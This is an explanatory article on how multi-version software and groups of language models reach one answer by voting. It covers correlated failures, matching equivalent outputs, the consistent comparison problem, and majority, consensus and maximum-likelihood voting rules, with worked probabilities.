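# Voting and Adjudication in Multi-Version Software and in Groups of Language Models

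## Several versions, one decision: the basic idea and its two histories

Multi-version software consists of two or more programs, called versions, that separate people or teams have written to do the same job. A procedure called the adjudicator turns their outputs into one result. The adjudicator can be a vote among the versions or a test that a single output has to pass. Engineers have used multi-version software mostly where a wrong output is dangerous. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, lists railway switching, aircraft flight control and the monitoring of nuclear reactors.

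Developers of language models have since adopted much the same procedures. They ask one model the same question many times and keep the most common answer, ask several models to judge a piece of work, or have one company's model check what another company's model wrote. In both fields, people reason that if several separate attempts produce the same output, that output is probably right. The reliability of this inference depends mainly on whether the attempts fail on the same inputs.

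The inference is older than electronic computers. Avizienis traces it to Dionysius Lardner, who wrote in the *Edinburgh Review* in 1834 that the surest check on a calculation is to have separate computers (then people who did calculations) repeat it, preferably by different methods. In an 1837 manuscript, Charles Babbage, the designer of mechanical calculating engines, proposed arranging a complicated formula in two or more distinct ways and preparing a set of cards for each. If the results agreed, he wrote, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all". This claim is too strong, because two arrangements of one formula will agree even when the formula itself is wrong.

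### Why a copy is not enough

The usual way to make hardware more reliable is to install duplicates. For example, three identical processors run the same program, and a voter compares their outputs. If a chip in one processor burns out, the other two outvote it. This works because physical faults tend to affect one unit at a time.

Smith points out in *A Survey of Software Fault Tolerance Techniques* that hardware can fail through physical degradation or poor design, while software fails only because somebody made a mistake in designing or writing it. Every copy of a program contains the same mistake, so if three copies run on three healthy processors and receive the input that triggers the bug, the voter will receive three matching wrong outputs.

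One response is to remove the bugs before release. No one in this literature objects to that, but Smith doubts that it can remove them all. Testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and a proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify. His example is a sorting program proved to always output words in alphabetical order. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the output contains the same words as the input.

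So some faults will remain, and no one knows which. Randell, Lee and Treleaven argue in *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* that this makes the hardware methods a poor fit for design faults. Those methods assume that designers can list the ways a component may fail and prepare for each. A design fault is something the designers failed to foresee, so a system that tolerates design faults has to cope with errors no one anticipated. Avizienis and others settled on writing the program again, separately, in the hope that the second programmer's oversights would differ from the first's. They called this design diversity.

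### The two founding designs

The recovery block came out of a long study of system reliability that Brian Randell started at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in 1970. He published the design in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978). The paper's stated aim was to cope with leftover design errors, particularly in system software, as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. A recovery block has a main program, one or more alternates, and an acceptance test, which checks a single output without comparing it with any other version's. If the main program's output fails the test, the system returns to its earlier state and runs an alternate. Restoring the earlier state was a large part of the contribution. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall that the 1975 paper also described the "domino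 effect", in which a single error makes several interacting processes lose all ability to recover because their recovery was not coordinated.

N-version programming began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1975, under the name "redundant programming". Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen published it under its present name in 1977. N teams write N programs from one specification, all the programs run, and a decision algorithm checks the outputs for a consensus. The method rests on what its founders called a conjecture that teams working independently will rarely put the same fault into their programs. Much of the method therefore consists of keeping the teams apart. Avizienis describes rules against "fault leaks", the routes by which a mistake can travel from one team to another, such as a casual conversation, a flawed manual or a compiler that both teams use. Teams may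 not talk to each other, and they must send every question about the specification in writing to a coordinating team. These rules cannot prevent faults that come from the specification itself, since an ambiguity or omission in it reaches every team.

A recovery block's acceptance test has to suit the particular job, so someone must be able to state in advance what an acceptable output looks like. An N-version system's decision algorithm only compares outputs, so much the same algorithm will serve for flight control or payroll, but it depends entirely on the versions having different faults. Avizienis notes that an error the acceptance test misses passes through a recovery block without triggering recovery, and that recovery in an N-version system goes wrong when most of the versions are in the same erroneous state. With only two versions, a vote can reveal a disagreement but cannot settle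 it, so the system then has to shut down safely or find some other way to recover.

### The arithmetic of independent voting

Suppose that three versions each fail on a randomly chosen input with probability p, and that their failures are independent, so that learning that one has failed tells you nothing about the others. Count the vote as a failure whenever fewer than two versions are right. Exactly two versions fail with probability 3p²(1 − p), because there are three ways to choose the pair, and all three fail with probability p³. The sum is

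3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.1 this gives 0.028, so the vote fails a little more than a quarter as often as a single version. Using five versions at the same p lowers this to about 0.0086. Voting reduces failures by a larger factor when the versions are more reliable, because the main term is proportional to p². At p = 0.001, the three-version vote fails about three times in a million.

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, applies the same reasoning to people. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems*, a group decides between two possible answers by majority vote, and its members are independent and competent, meaning more likely to be right than wrong. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and the chance of a correct majority approaches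 certainty as the group grows without limit. A separate survey, *Jury theorems*, calls these results the growing-reliability thesis and the infallibility thesis. Competence matters as much as independence, since three independent voters who are each wrong 60% of the time produce a wrong majority about 65% of the time.

The weak point in the software case is the assumption that versions fail independently. Arlat and colleagues (1990), in *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems*, model a three-version system with the same kind of expression for independent faults, which they round to 3p². They then add a term, which is not squared, for related faults, which two or three versions share because of the specification or some dependence between the designs. Suppose that each version fails from independent faults once in a thousand runs, and that each pair of versions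 also shares a fault that shows up once in a hundred thousand runs. Shared faults then cause only about 2% of any one version's failures but about 90% of the vote's failures, because they defeat the vote 30 times in a million runs, while independent faults defeat it about 3 times.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 separately written programs gave clear evidence that real versions do not fail independently.

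### Failing together, and agreeing on the wrong answer

A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input. A single coincident failure is weak evidence that the versions' failures are related, since two independent versions that each fail on a tenth of all inputs will both fail on about one input in a hundred. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, call failures correlated when the measured rate of coincident failure differs significantly from the rate expected by chance.

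The failure correlation, phi, puts a number on this for a pair of versions. It needs only their pass/fail records on the same inputs:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| Version B | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |

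Both versions fail on one input and both pass on seven. On one input only A fails, and on one only B fails. To get phi, multiply the two counts on which the versions match, subtract the product of the two counts on which they differ, and divide by the square root of the product of A's failures, A's passes, B's failures and B's passes:

phi = (1 × 7 − 1 × 1) / √(2 × 8 × 2 × 8) = 6/16 = 0.375.

Phi is 1 if the versions fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 if their failures are unrelated, and negative if they tend to fail on different inputs. Ten inputs are far too few to estimate it reliably. For two versions with the same failure probability p, the chance that both fail on an input is p² + phi × p(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and phi = 0.375, this is about 0.044, compared with 0.01 if the failures were independent. If a three-version vote counts as a failure whenever fewer than two outputs are correct,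 a vote that includes this pair has a failure probability of at least 0.044, however good the third version is. If phi is 1 for every pair, the vote fails exactly as often as one version alone.

Phi can be undefined for good software, because the record of a version that never fails has no variation. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) compared programs on a million test inputs. Of 761 pairs written in different programming languages, 615 had no phi because at least one program in the pair never failed.

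Phi also doesn't reflect what the wrong outputs were, which can change the result of a vote. Suppose three programs decide whether a given year is a leap year. Two of the programmers remember that leap years are divisible by four but forget that most century years are exceptions. For 1900, their programs both return "yes" and outvote the third, which is correct. The two outputs are an identical-and-wrong answer, and nothing in the votes distinguishes them from a correct agreement. If the two wrong programs had returned different outputs, the voter would have found no majority and could have raised an alarm. Arlat and colleagues call a failure benign when the system delivers no result and catastrophic when it delivers a wrong one. In their model, independent faults produce distinct errors, while related faults produce similar ones.

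The chance that wrong answers coincide depends partly on the output space, the set of distinct answers a version could give. Kim and colleagues observe that with only two possible answers, all incorrect answers are identical, so any two versions that fail on the same input also agree. A larger output space helps when mistakes are unrelated, because they will usually produce different wrong answers, but it helps much less when versions share a mistake. If the leap-year programs had to count the days between two dates, the two written by programmers who forgot the century rule would still give the same wrong number, even with thousands of possible answers.

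*Reliability of voting in fault-tolerant software systems for small output-spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1990) presents a reliability model that distinguishes agreement from correctness. The voter can detect only whether the versions agree. Inferring correctness from agreement requires additional information, such as an estimate of how often the versions make the same mistake.

### The same schemes with language models

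Each of the classical schemes has a rough counterpart in current work with language models.

| Classical scheme | Language-model counterpart | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting (accept an answer that more than half the versions give) or consensus voting (accept the commonest answer, even below half) | Self-consistency: sample one model many times on a question and take the most common final answer | The best-supported output wins |
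| Acceptance test | Tests run on generated code; verifiers, which score a single answer | One output faces a check on its own |
| Back-to-back testing: run the versions on the same inputs before release and investigate every difference | Differential testing of generated code | A disagreement points to a fault |
| Independent teams | Juries, in which several models judge the same output; review by another developer's model | The parties should have different blind spots |

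Ron and colleagues followed the original method most closely, replacing the human teams with coding agents, systems in which a language model writes, runs and corrects programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and gave each the specification that Knight and Leveson had used. Hiring that many independent human teams would be expensive, but generating the programs is now fairly easy. The old worry about a common background still applies, because the models share training data and sometimes ancestry, much as Knight and Leveson's students shared a university curriculum.

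Self-consistency is a looser match for N-version programming. N-version programming takes care to keep its teams apart, while repeated samples from one model share all their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The samples differ only through the random choices made in generating text. An error caused by those choices is rather like a hardware fault. It affects one sample but not the next, and a vote will usually remove it. A misconception stored in the weights is like a software fault. It can appear in most of the samples, and taking more of them then makes the wrong answer look better supported.

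Juries also differ from the classical scheme in that a model acting as a judge usually rates an existing answer, whereas a version in an N-version system computes its own. The judge may therefore accept a plausible mistake that it would not have made itself. Often the only possible verdicts are "acceptable" and "not acceptable", so judges who err together necessarily agree. In rating existing answers, a jury is closer to an acceptance test with several members than to a set of versions. Avizienis had noticed that the two founding designs converge if the acceptance test consists of several independent computations and a vote, but each of his computations had to produce the output afresh.

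## Deciding when two outputs count as the same answer

A vote counts matching outputs, so someone first has to decide what qualifies as a match, and that decision can change the winner. Suppose a language model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Three answers read "Canberra", three read "Canberra, in the ACT" and four read "Sydney". If the adjudicator compares the text exactly, Sydney wins with four votes, against three for each of the others. If it ignores the added detail, Canberra wins by six to four.

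A rule can also be too loose. Suppose four answers name Canberra, three Sydney and three Melbourne. A rule that treated Sydney and Melbourne as the same answer would report a majority of six for a wrong answer. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), splitting one answer into several groups makes a model's measured confidence too low, and merging different answers makes it too high. The rule also determines the size of the output space, because treating more outputs as equal leaves fewer distinct answers.

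### Exact match, tolerance and the median

The simplest rule requires two outputs to match bit for bit. Smith notes that it works the same way in every application. It never counts different outputs as the same, but it often fails to match equivalent ones because computers store most fractions approximately. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6.

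The usual method is to set a tolerance and treat two numbers as equal if they differ by less than that amount. Smith warns that special comparison code may contain faults of its own, and a short square-root program in his survey has one. The program squares its result and compares the square with the original number, allowing a relative error of one in a hundred thousand. As printed, the check subtracts the original number from the square, divides by the original number and tests whether the quotient is below the tolerance, without taking the absolute value. Any result that is too small therefore passes, including 0 as the square root of 4.

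A correctly coded tolerance still has to be the right size. If it is too narrow, the voter treats correct results that differ only by rounding as different answers, and if it is too wide, the voter counts a wrong result and a right one as the same answer.

Whatever the size of the tolerance, matching within it is not transitive, so it does not sort outputs into groups by itself. For example, with a tolerance of 0.5 and outputs A = 10.0, B = 10.4 and C = 10.8, A matches B and B matches C, but A and C differ by 0.8 and do not match. The adjudicator finds two votes against one if it compares everything with A, but a unanimous vote if it compares everything with B.

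Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, deals with this by choosing one answer as the anchor and comparing every other answer only with it, so A and C never need to match. His procedure decides which language-model answers a program may act on without human review. The result can still depend on which answer is the anchor, though this never happened in his data with a numerical tolerance of one part in a million.

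For numbers, an adjudicator can also return the median, which avoids having to decide whether outputs are equal. With three versions, this protects well against one bad value, because if two outputs are correct, the median is either one of them or a number between them. The median cannot split a majority, because it does not form groups. But it also returns a number when the outputs are far apart. Given 5, 90 and 400, it returns 90 with no warning, so a system that needs to detect disagreement has to check the spread separately.

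### Correct versions that take different branches

Tolerances work best when small differences in calculation lead to small differences in output, but many programs do not behave that way. Suppose a train controller must brake hard if the speed is above 100 and leave the brakes off otherwise. One version calculates the speed as 99.99 and another as 100.01. Both values are accurate enough, but the first version sends a 0% braking command and the second sends 80%. At a true speed of about 100, either command may be acceptable.

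Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that no one can guarantee that separately written versions will get the same result when they compare a finite-precision value with a threshold. With three versions and one threshold, two will still agree, and the vote succeeds. Pullum, in the textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, explains that a second threshold can make the vote fail, because the two versions that agreed at the first may land on opposite sides of the second. The voter then has three very different outputs, all acceptable, and no majority. The system can therefore fail even when every version is fault-free and would have worked on its own.

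Applying a tolerance at the vote doesn't help, because the outputs are already 0% and 80%, and a tolerance wide enough to match them would match almost anything. Applying it to the comparison inside each version only moves the threshold. If the versions brake only above 100.05, they agree when their values are 99.99 and 100.01 but disagree when their values are 100.04 and 100.06. Rounding to the nearest whole number causes the same problem at 100.49 and 100.51.

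Brilliant and colleagues proved that this holds for any such repair. The versions would need a rule that each could apply to its own value without communicating, and that always gave nearby values the same representation. The only such rule maps every value to one constant. With whole numbers, for example, the rule must give 0 and 1 the same representation, then 1 and 2, and so on, so as in the chain from A to B to C, all of them end up with the same one.

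Pullum dismisses three ways around the problem as impractical: picking a result at random, using exact arithmetic, and making the versions agree on intermediate values before comparing them with anything. Some experimenters have nevertheless used a form of the last one. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a design method that requires the specification to name "cross-check points" at which the versions vote during the calculation. Every version must then calculate the same quantity at the same stage, which leaves the teams less room to design their programs differently.

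Brilliant and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which depends on how much the system remembers:

- If each output depends only on the current inputs, a version that comes too close to a threshold can send a "no confidence" signal, and the voter ignores its result. The inputs soon move away from the threshold. Until they do, the system has fewer votes and less protection, or none.
- If the system stores a state that it keeps re-evaluating, such as a flight mode based on height above the ground, the version must keep signalling until it has re-evaluated that state. This can take unacceptably long.
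- If the system makes a decision and never revisits it, the versions may stay apart for good. One version might decide that a sensor has failed and ignore it from then on, while the others continue to use it. Here the only practical course is to switch to a backup or a fail-safe system.

### Questions with several correct answers

Some tasks have several correct answers even when the arithmetic is exact. The equation x³ − 7x² + 14x − 8 = 0 has the roots 1, 2 and 4. Three correct programs that each return one root may return three different numbers, so that no two outputs match. Averaging them gives 2.33, which is not a root. According to Smith, multiple correct outputs "particularly plagued" voting in the experiments R. K. Scott ran for his 1983 thesis, where three-version systems were less reliable than the best version in each.

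When an equation has several roots, a looser comparison rule does not help, because the correct answers are different. One can instead narrow the question, for example by asking for the smallest root, or check each answer separately by substituting it into the equation, which is an acceptance test rather than a vote.

Agreement can also mislead when a question has more than one valid answer. Bartsch, Jorgensen and Rosati (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, asked OpenAI models to continue number sequences that had several valid continuations. The models were 67% to 82% consistent on average, but they usually still gave substantial probability to other continuations. A vote would have made the other valid answers look wrong just because the model preferred one of them.

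### Extracting and normalising a final answer

Comparing outputs is harder with language models because they embed their answers in prose. Self-consistency, the vote over repeated samples, therefore needs a program that extracts each final answer and puts it in a standard form. Chejarla gives a typical set of rules. The program strips units and thousands separators from numbers. For short text, it ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles, then requires an exact match. For dates, it treats a missing month or day as matching any value.

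These rules still treat some equivalent answers as different, such as "Yale" and "Yale University", and some different answers as the same. A program that strips units will match 5 kilometres with 5 miles unless the question has fixed the unit. The date rule has the same flaw as a numerical tolerance, because it matches "2000" with both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. Normalisation works well when answers must take a narrow form, such as a number or an option letter, but a summary or an essay has no final answer to extract.

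### Asking a model to find the most consistent response

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues at Google (2023) proposed a way to vote on free-form text in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. They sampled a model several times, usually eight, put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. The model had to find the matches and weigh them itself. In one example, the answers were lists of names and no two lists were the same, so a vote requiring exact matches would have found no agreement. The model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

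With Google's PaLM 2-L, the method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 90.4% for ordinary self-consistency and 85.7% for a single answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions where ordinary self-consistency does not apply, the method raised the truthfulness score from 62.1 to 67.7.

The weakness of this method is that no one can inspect its comparison rule. The model may miss that two differently worded responses give the same answer, or it may treat similar reasoning as agreement when the conclusions differ. It outputs only the chosen response, without groups or vote counts that could reveal either error. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues went from eight samples to 16, which they attribute to imperfect counting and trouble with long prompts. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer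 Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025), which proposes a competing method, also reports that selection by the model loses accuracy on short-answer benchmarks. It is also unclear whether the model always compares the responses. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives an example in which a model worked through competing answers to a mathematics problem step by step, and another in which it immediately gave a verdict on competing programs.

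### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy makes the groups explicit. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set out its three steps. First, sample several answers. Next, put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true the other must be too. A language model or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment makes this judgement. Finally, calculate the entropy of the groups,

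H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. H is 0 if all the answers fall into one group, and it rises as they spread out. The method's purpose is to measure uncertainty, but the same groups can serve for a vote.

Grouping errors can raise or lower this number, as the ten answers about Australia show. Six votes for Canberra and four for Sydney give an entropy of 0.67, but splitting the Canberra answers into two groups of three raises it to 1.09. In the other example, with four votes for Canberra and three each for Sydney and Melbourne, the true value is 1.09, and merging the Sydney and Melbourne answers lowers it to 0.67.

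A mutual entailment test can separate answers that agree. During the work behind *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), several samples correctly named Canberra and then added invented details about its region or history. The short answers did not entail those details, so the test failed, and the measured entropy reached its maximum even though nearly all the samples agreed. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each sample first and group only those answers.

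Entailment judgements need not be transitive either, so each method needs a rule for building groups from pairs. In Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes it, a new answer must match one representative of a group. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) requires a match with at least one member. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, groups all answers connected by a chain of matches. A looser rule splits up fewer equivalent answers but may merge more that differ.

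Several recent audits give error rates, though they measure different things:

| Audit | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McCabe and colleagues | Pairs of answers that a human considered equivalent but the method separated | 11% with an entailment model, 20% with a language model |
| *What and Whose Knowledge?* | Claims left out of a group they belonged to | 13.79% |
| *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) | Overall accuracy of the groups | 94%; most errors were splits |
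| Chejarla | Merged pairs that were clearly wrong | 16 of 200 |

Grouping errors affect a vote less than the figures for pairs suggest. If a method wrongly puts six of 100 equivalent answers in groups of their own, it separates about 12% of all pairs, but the remaining 94 answers still win easily. In the 94% audit, the typical error was to separate different ways of saying "I don't know", which matters little if the vote is about the substantive answers.

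Chejarla's wrong merges are more worrying because, if a system acts automatically when answers agree, a merge can let a wrong answer through, whereas a split usually leads to a needless human review. Ten of the 16 were pairs of distinct names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", that a small entailment model classified as equivalent. He suggests a larger model would avoid most of these wrong merges, and only one person labelled the pairs. Still, when he replaced exact matching with the small model on two sets of short-answer questions, every agreement-based method became worse at detecting errors.

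### Grouping programs by what they do

Two programs can do the same job with entirely different code, so comparing their text is of little use. The usual method, which Chen and colleagues describe, is to run all the candidates on the same inputs, group those that produce the same outputs and select a program from the largest group.

Two programs may return the same table with its columns in a different order, or the same number with different rounding, and strict comparison will count them as different answers. On ARCADE, a set of data-analysis tasks in Python, Chen and colleagues found that voting with strict matching solved 29.8% of the tasks, while voting with a looser rule that used heuristics to recognise equivalent outputs solved 30.3%. A single program without voting solved 26.0%, so most of the gain came from voting rather than from the looser matching.

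Merging happens when the inputs fail to reveal a difference. A leap-year program that omits the century rule gives the same answers as a correct one for 2023, 2024 and even 2000. If those are the only test inputs, the two programs land in one group and their votes are counted together. Adding 1900 separates them, so developers often generate extra inputs before they group the programs. But extra inputs can only divide groups, and each one may also separate two correct programs that differ in some harmless detail.

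## Choosing a voting rule: majority, consensus or weighted

The adjudicator groups the outputs and counts the versions in each group. Five versions might split 3–1–1 or 2–2–1, and the adjudicator uses a voting rule to turn that split into a decision.

The simplest family of rules is m-out-of-N voting, which accepts an answer if at least m of the N versions give it. Majority voting sets m to the smallest whole number above N/2, so an answer needs two votes out of three or three out of five. Two-out-of-N voting accepts any answer that at least two versions give, however many versions there are. *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance* (Vouk and McAllister, 1991) cites an earlier proof that m never needs to exceed two if failures are independent and the output space is large, because two wrong answers would then rarely match by chance. In a small output space, two-out-of-N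 voting can accept conflicting answers. For example, if five versions answer "yes, yes, no, no, no", both "yes" and "no" have enough votes.

McAllister and colleagues devised consensus voting for small output spaces. They imagined 11 versions and three possible answers. A majority is six votes, so if the correct answer gets five votes and the others get three each, majority voting returns nothing, even though one answer is clearly ahead. Consensus voting works as follows:

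1. If an answer has a majority, choose it.
2. Otherwise, if one answer has more votes than any other, choose it.
3. Otherwise, choose at random among the answers tied for the most votes.

When votes split 5–5–1 and one of the two leading answers is correct, the third step succeeds half the time. A system with an acceptance test can run it on the tied answers instead of choosing at random.

Tsarev, Durmuş and colleagues point out in *Application of majority voting and consensus voting algorithms in N-version software* (2018) that consensus voting returns an output even when no two versions agree. The system should therefore report the vote count along with the answer.

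### The number of possible answers

Suppose that five versions are each right 40% of the time and fail independently. If there are only two possible answers, all wrong versions agree, so the vote is right only when at least three versions are:

10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ = 0.317.

This is worse than using one version. Now suppose that wrong answers never coincide. Any matching pair must then be correct, and a two-out-of-five rule is right whenever at least two versions are:

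1 − (0.6)⁵ − 5(0.4)(0.6)⁴ = 0.663.

The versions are no better than before. The only change is that their mistakes no longer support each other.

Most systems fall between these extremes. Let r be the size of the output space, and assume that the r − 1 wrong answers are equally likely. With r = 3, consensus voting gains on majority voting when exactly two versions are right, which happens with probability 0.346. The other three versions all give the same wrong answer a quarter of the time, and the vote fails. Otherwise they split two to one, and the correct answer is in a tie that a random choice resolves correctly half the time. The same calculation for other values of r gives these probabilities of a correct result:

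| Possible answers | Majority voting | Consensus voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.317 | 0.447 |
| 4 | 0.317 | 0.509 |
| 11 | 0.317 | 0.639 |
| Wrong answers never coincide | 0.317 | 0.715 |

A larger output space does not improve majority voting, because it always requires three votes. Consensus voting is identical to majority voting at r = 2 (with an odd number of versions) and approaches two-out-of-N voting as r grows. The last figure in the table is above 0.663 only because consensus voting also picks an output at random when all five differ, and this pick is correct one time in five if one version is right.

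McAllister and colleagues proved that adding versions helps only if their reliability is above 1/r, where r is the number of possible answers. In their calculations for three possible answers, going from five versions to 15 raises the reliability of consensus voting from 0.447 to 0.534 if each version is right 40% of the time, but lowers it from 0.279 to 0.242 if each is right 30% of the time. A version that is right with probability p gives each wrong answer with probability (1 − p)/(r − 1), which is less than p exactly when p is greater than 1/r. Below that threshold, each wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, so adding versions makes the vote more likely to choose a wrong answer.

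They also calculated the "correctness factor", the probability that an answer is correct given the number of versions that agree on it. For 15 independent versions and two possible answers, this probability depends on the margin of the vote. If each version is right 80% of the time, an answer that wins by eight votes to seven is correct with probability 0.8, so the 15 versions together are no more informative than one. Nine votes to six raises this to about 0.985. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that each version is right more than 50% of the time. If each is right only 49% of the time, even a unanimous answer is correct with probability 0.354.

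### Consensus voting on 20 real programs

These results assume that versions fail independently, so Vouk and McAllister tested the rules on programs known to fail together. They took 20 versions of an avionics program from an earlier experiment, as they stood before final testing, when they still had many faults. Failure rates ranged from 0.4% to 63%. The researchers used one set of 500 random inputs to estimate the versions' reliabilities and another to test the voting rules. On 15 inputs, eight of a group of 17 versions gave the same wrong answer.

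In one five-version system, the correct answer won by a majority in 285 cases, by a plurality short of a majority in 181, and by random tie-break in nine. Consensus voting was right in 475 of 500 cases, and majority voting in 285. With five versions, such a plurality requires a 2–1–1–1 split, so in those 181 cases two versions gave the correct answer and the other three gave three different wrong ones.

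The comparison favours consensus voting because the study counts no answer as a failure. Consensus voting therefore cannot do worse than majority voting, since it keeps every majority winner and adds some successes. But in the 190 cases where only consensus voting succeeded, majority voting would have reported a disagreement, not a wrong answer. Consensus voting also returned 25 wrong answers, which an operator could not have recognised as wrong from the output alone.

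### When one version is much better than the others

In another system, consensus voting did far worse than version 10, one of the three versions it combined. Version 10 failed on two of the first 500 inputs and none of the second 500, while the other two versions were wrong more often than right. Majority voting was correct in only 209 cases. In 289 others, all three outputs differed, so consensus voting amounted to a guess, which was right about 30% of the time. Because all votes counted equally, a correct answer from version 10 was sure to be chosen only when one of the weaker versions agreed with it.

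Uneven reliability isn't always harmful. McAllister and colleagues simulated five versions with reliabilities from 0.357 to 0.819 and four possible answers. Consensus voting reached a reliability of 0.851, slightly better than the best version, but majority voting reached only 0.735. For a fixed average reliability, some spread helps the vote because the stronger versions agree on the correct answer more often. However, the best single version improves faster as the spread grows. In a simulation by Vouk and McAllister with an average reliability of 0.95, the best version became more reliable than the vote once the standard deviation of the reliabilities passed about 0.03.

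Discarding the weakest version can make majority voting less reliable. In one of the simulated five-version systems, one version had a reliability of 0.99999 and another had 0.877. Removing the weaker of the two lowered the reliability of majority voting from 0.99953 to 0.99635, because a majority of four versions still needs three votes.

### Shared wrong answers shrink the output space

The threshold of 1/r assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly. If most failures produce the same wrong answer, the effective number of answers is much smaller than r. McAllister and colleagues simulated this with five versions, each right 95% of the time. With four possible answers and evenly spread wrong answers, consensus voting had a reliability of 0.99994. With 11 possible answers but 99.91% of failures producing the same one, reliability fell to 0.99884, the same as for majority voting, because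 there were effectively only two answers.

Counting the possible answers therefore gives an optimistic value of r. If a multiple-choice question with four options has one very tempting wrong option, versions that are each right 40% of the time, well above 1/4, can still lose the vote consistently. The correct answer has to be more common than the most common wrong answer, and developers can check this only on questions whose answers they know.

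A shared mistake limited the benefit of voting among 48 programs written by coding agents. Ron and colleagues ran every possible trio of these programs on a million inputs and counted a trio as failing on an input when at least two members failed. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a trio on 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs because two of their members failed on the same ones. Many of the faulty programs had calculated the circle passing through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, so a developer who could have identified one of them would not have needed a vote.

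### Weighting votes by past reliability

If the versions' reliabilities are known, the adjudicator can use them. Leung proposed a way to do this in *Maximum Likelihood Voting for Fault-Tolerant Software with Finite Output-Space* (1995). For each candidate answer, the adjudicator assumes that the answer is correct and calculates how probable the observed outputs would then be. It multiplies together pᵢ for every version that gave the answer and (1 − pᵢ)/(r − 1) for every version that gave a different one, where pᵢ is the reliability of version i. The answer with the largest product wins. This is the same as giving each version the weight

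wᵢ = ln[(r − 1)pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]

and adding up the weights behind each answer. A version with reliability 1/r gets a weight of zero, and one below 1/r gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

Suppose that a version with reliability 0.95 answers A and two versions with reliability 0.6 answer B. With two possible answers, the product for A is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the product for B is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. A wins despite having fewer votes, and its probability of being correct is 0.152/0.170, or about 89%. With 11 possible answers, the products are 0.00152 for A and 0.0018 for B, so B wins. The two weaker versions would rarely give the same wrong answer by chance when there are 10 wrong answers, so their agreement outweighs the better version's higher reliability.

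If all versions have the same reliability and it is above 1/r, the weights are equal and the weighted rule reduces to consensus voting, or to majority voting when r = 2. Weighting therefore matters most when reliabilities differ. In Leung's numerical results, the weighted rule beat both unweighted rules, especially when reliabilities differed widely.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on the same 20 avionics programs. The programs returned decimal numbers, so r was enormous and unknown. They set r to the number of distinct outputs the adjudicator received on each input, and found that fixing it at 20 instead made little difference. They broke ties by taking the output of the most reliable version, which usually worked better than choosing at random.

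Maximum-likelihood voting usually beat both consensus and majority voting, most clearly when the versions had low or uneven reliabilities. It was usually at least as reliable as the best single version, whereas the unweighted rules often were not. Its advantage over the unweighted rules was smaller with seven versions than with three. It also requires extra testing to estimate each version's reliability before the vote.

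There were exceptions, such as a five-version system in which maximum-likelihood voting was right in 481 cases, majority voting in 486 and consensus voting in 494. One member of that system, version 10, was right in all 500. This can happen because the weights are calculated as if every vote were independent evidence. With two answers in contention, three versions that are each right 90% of the time outweigh one that is right 99.6% of the time, even if all three have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues concluded that such exceptions raise safety concerns about using maximum-likelihood voting where lives depend on the result.

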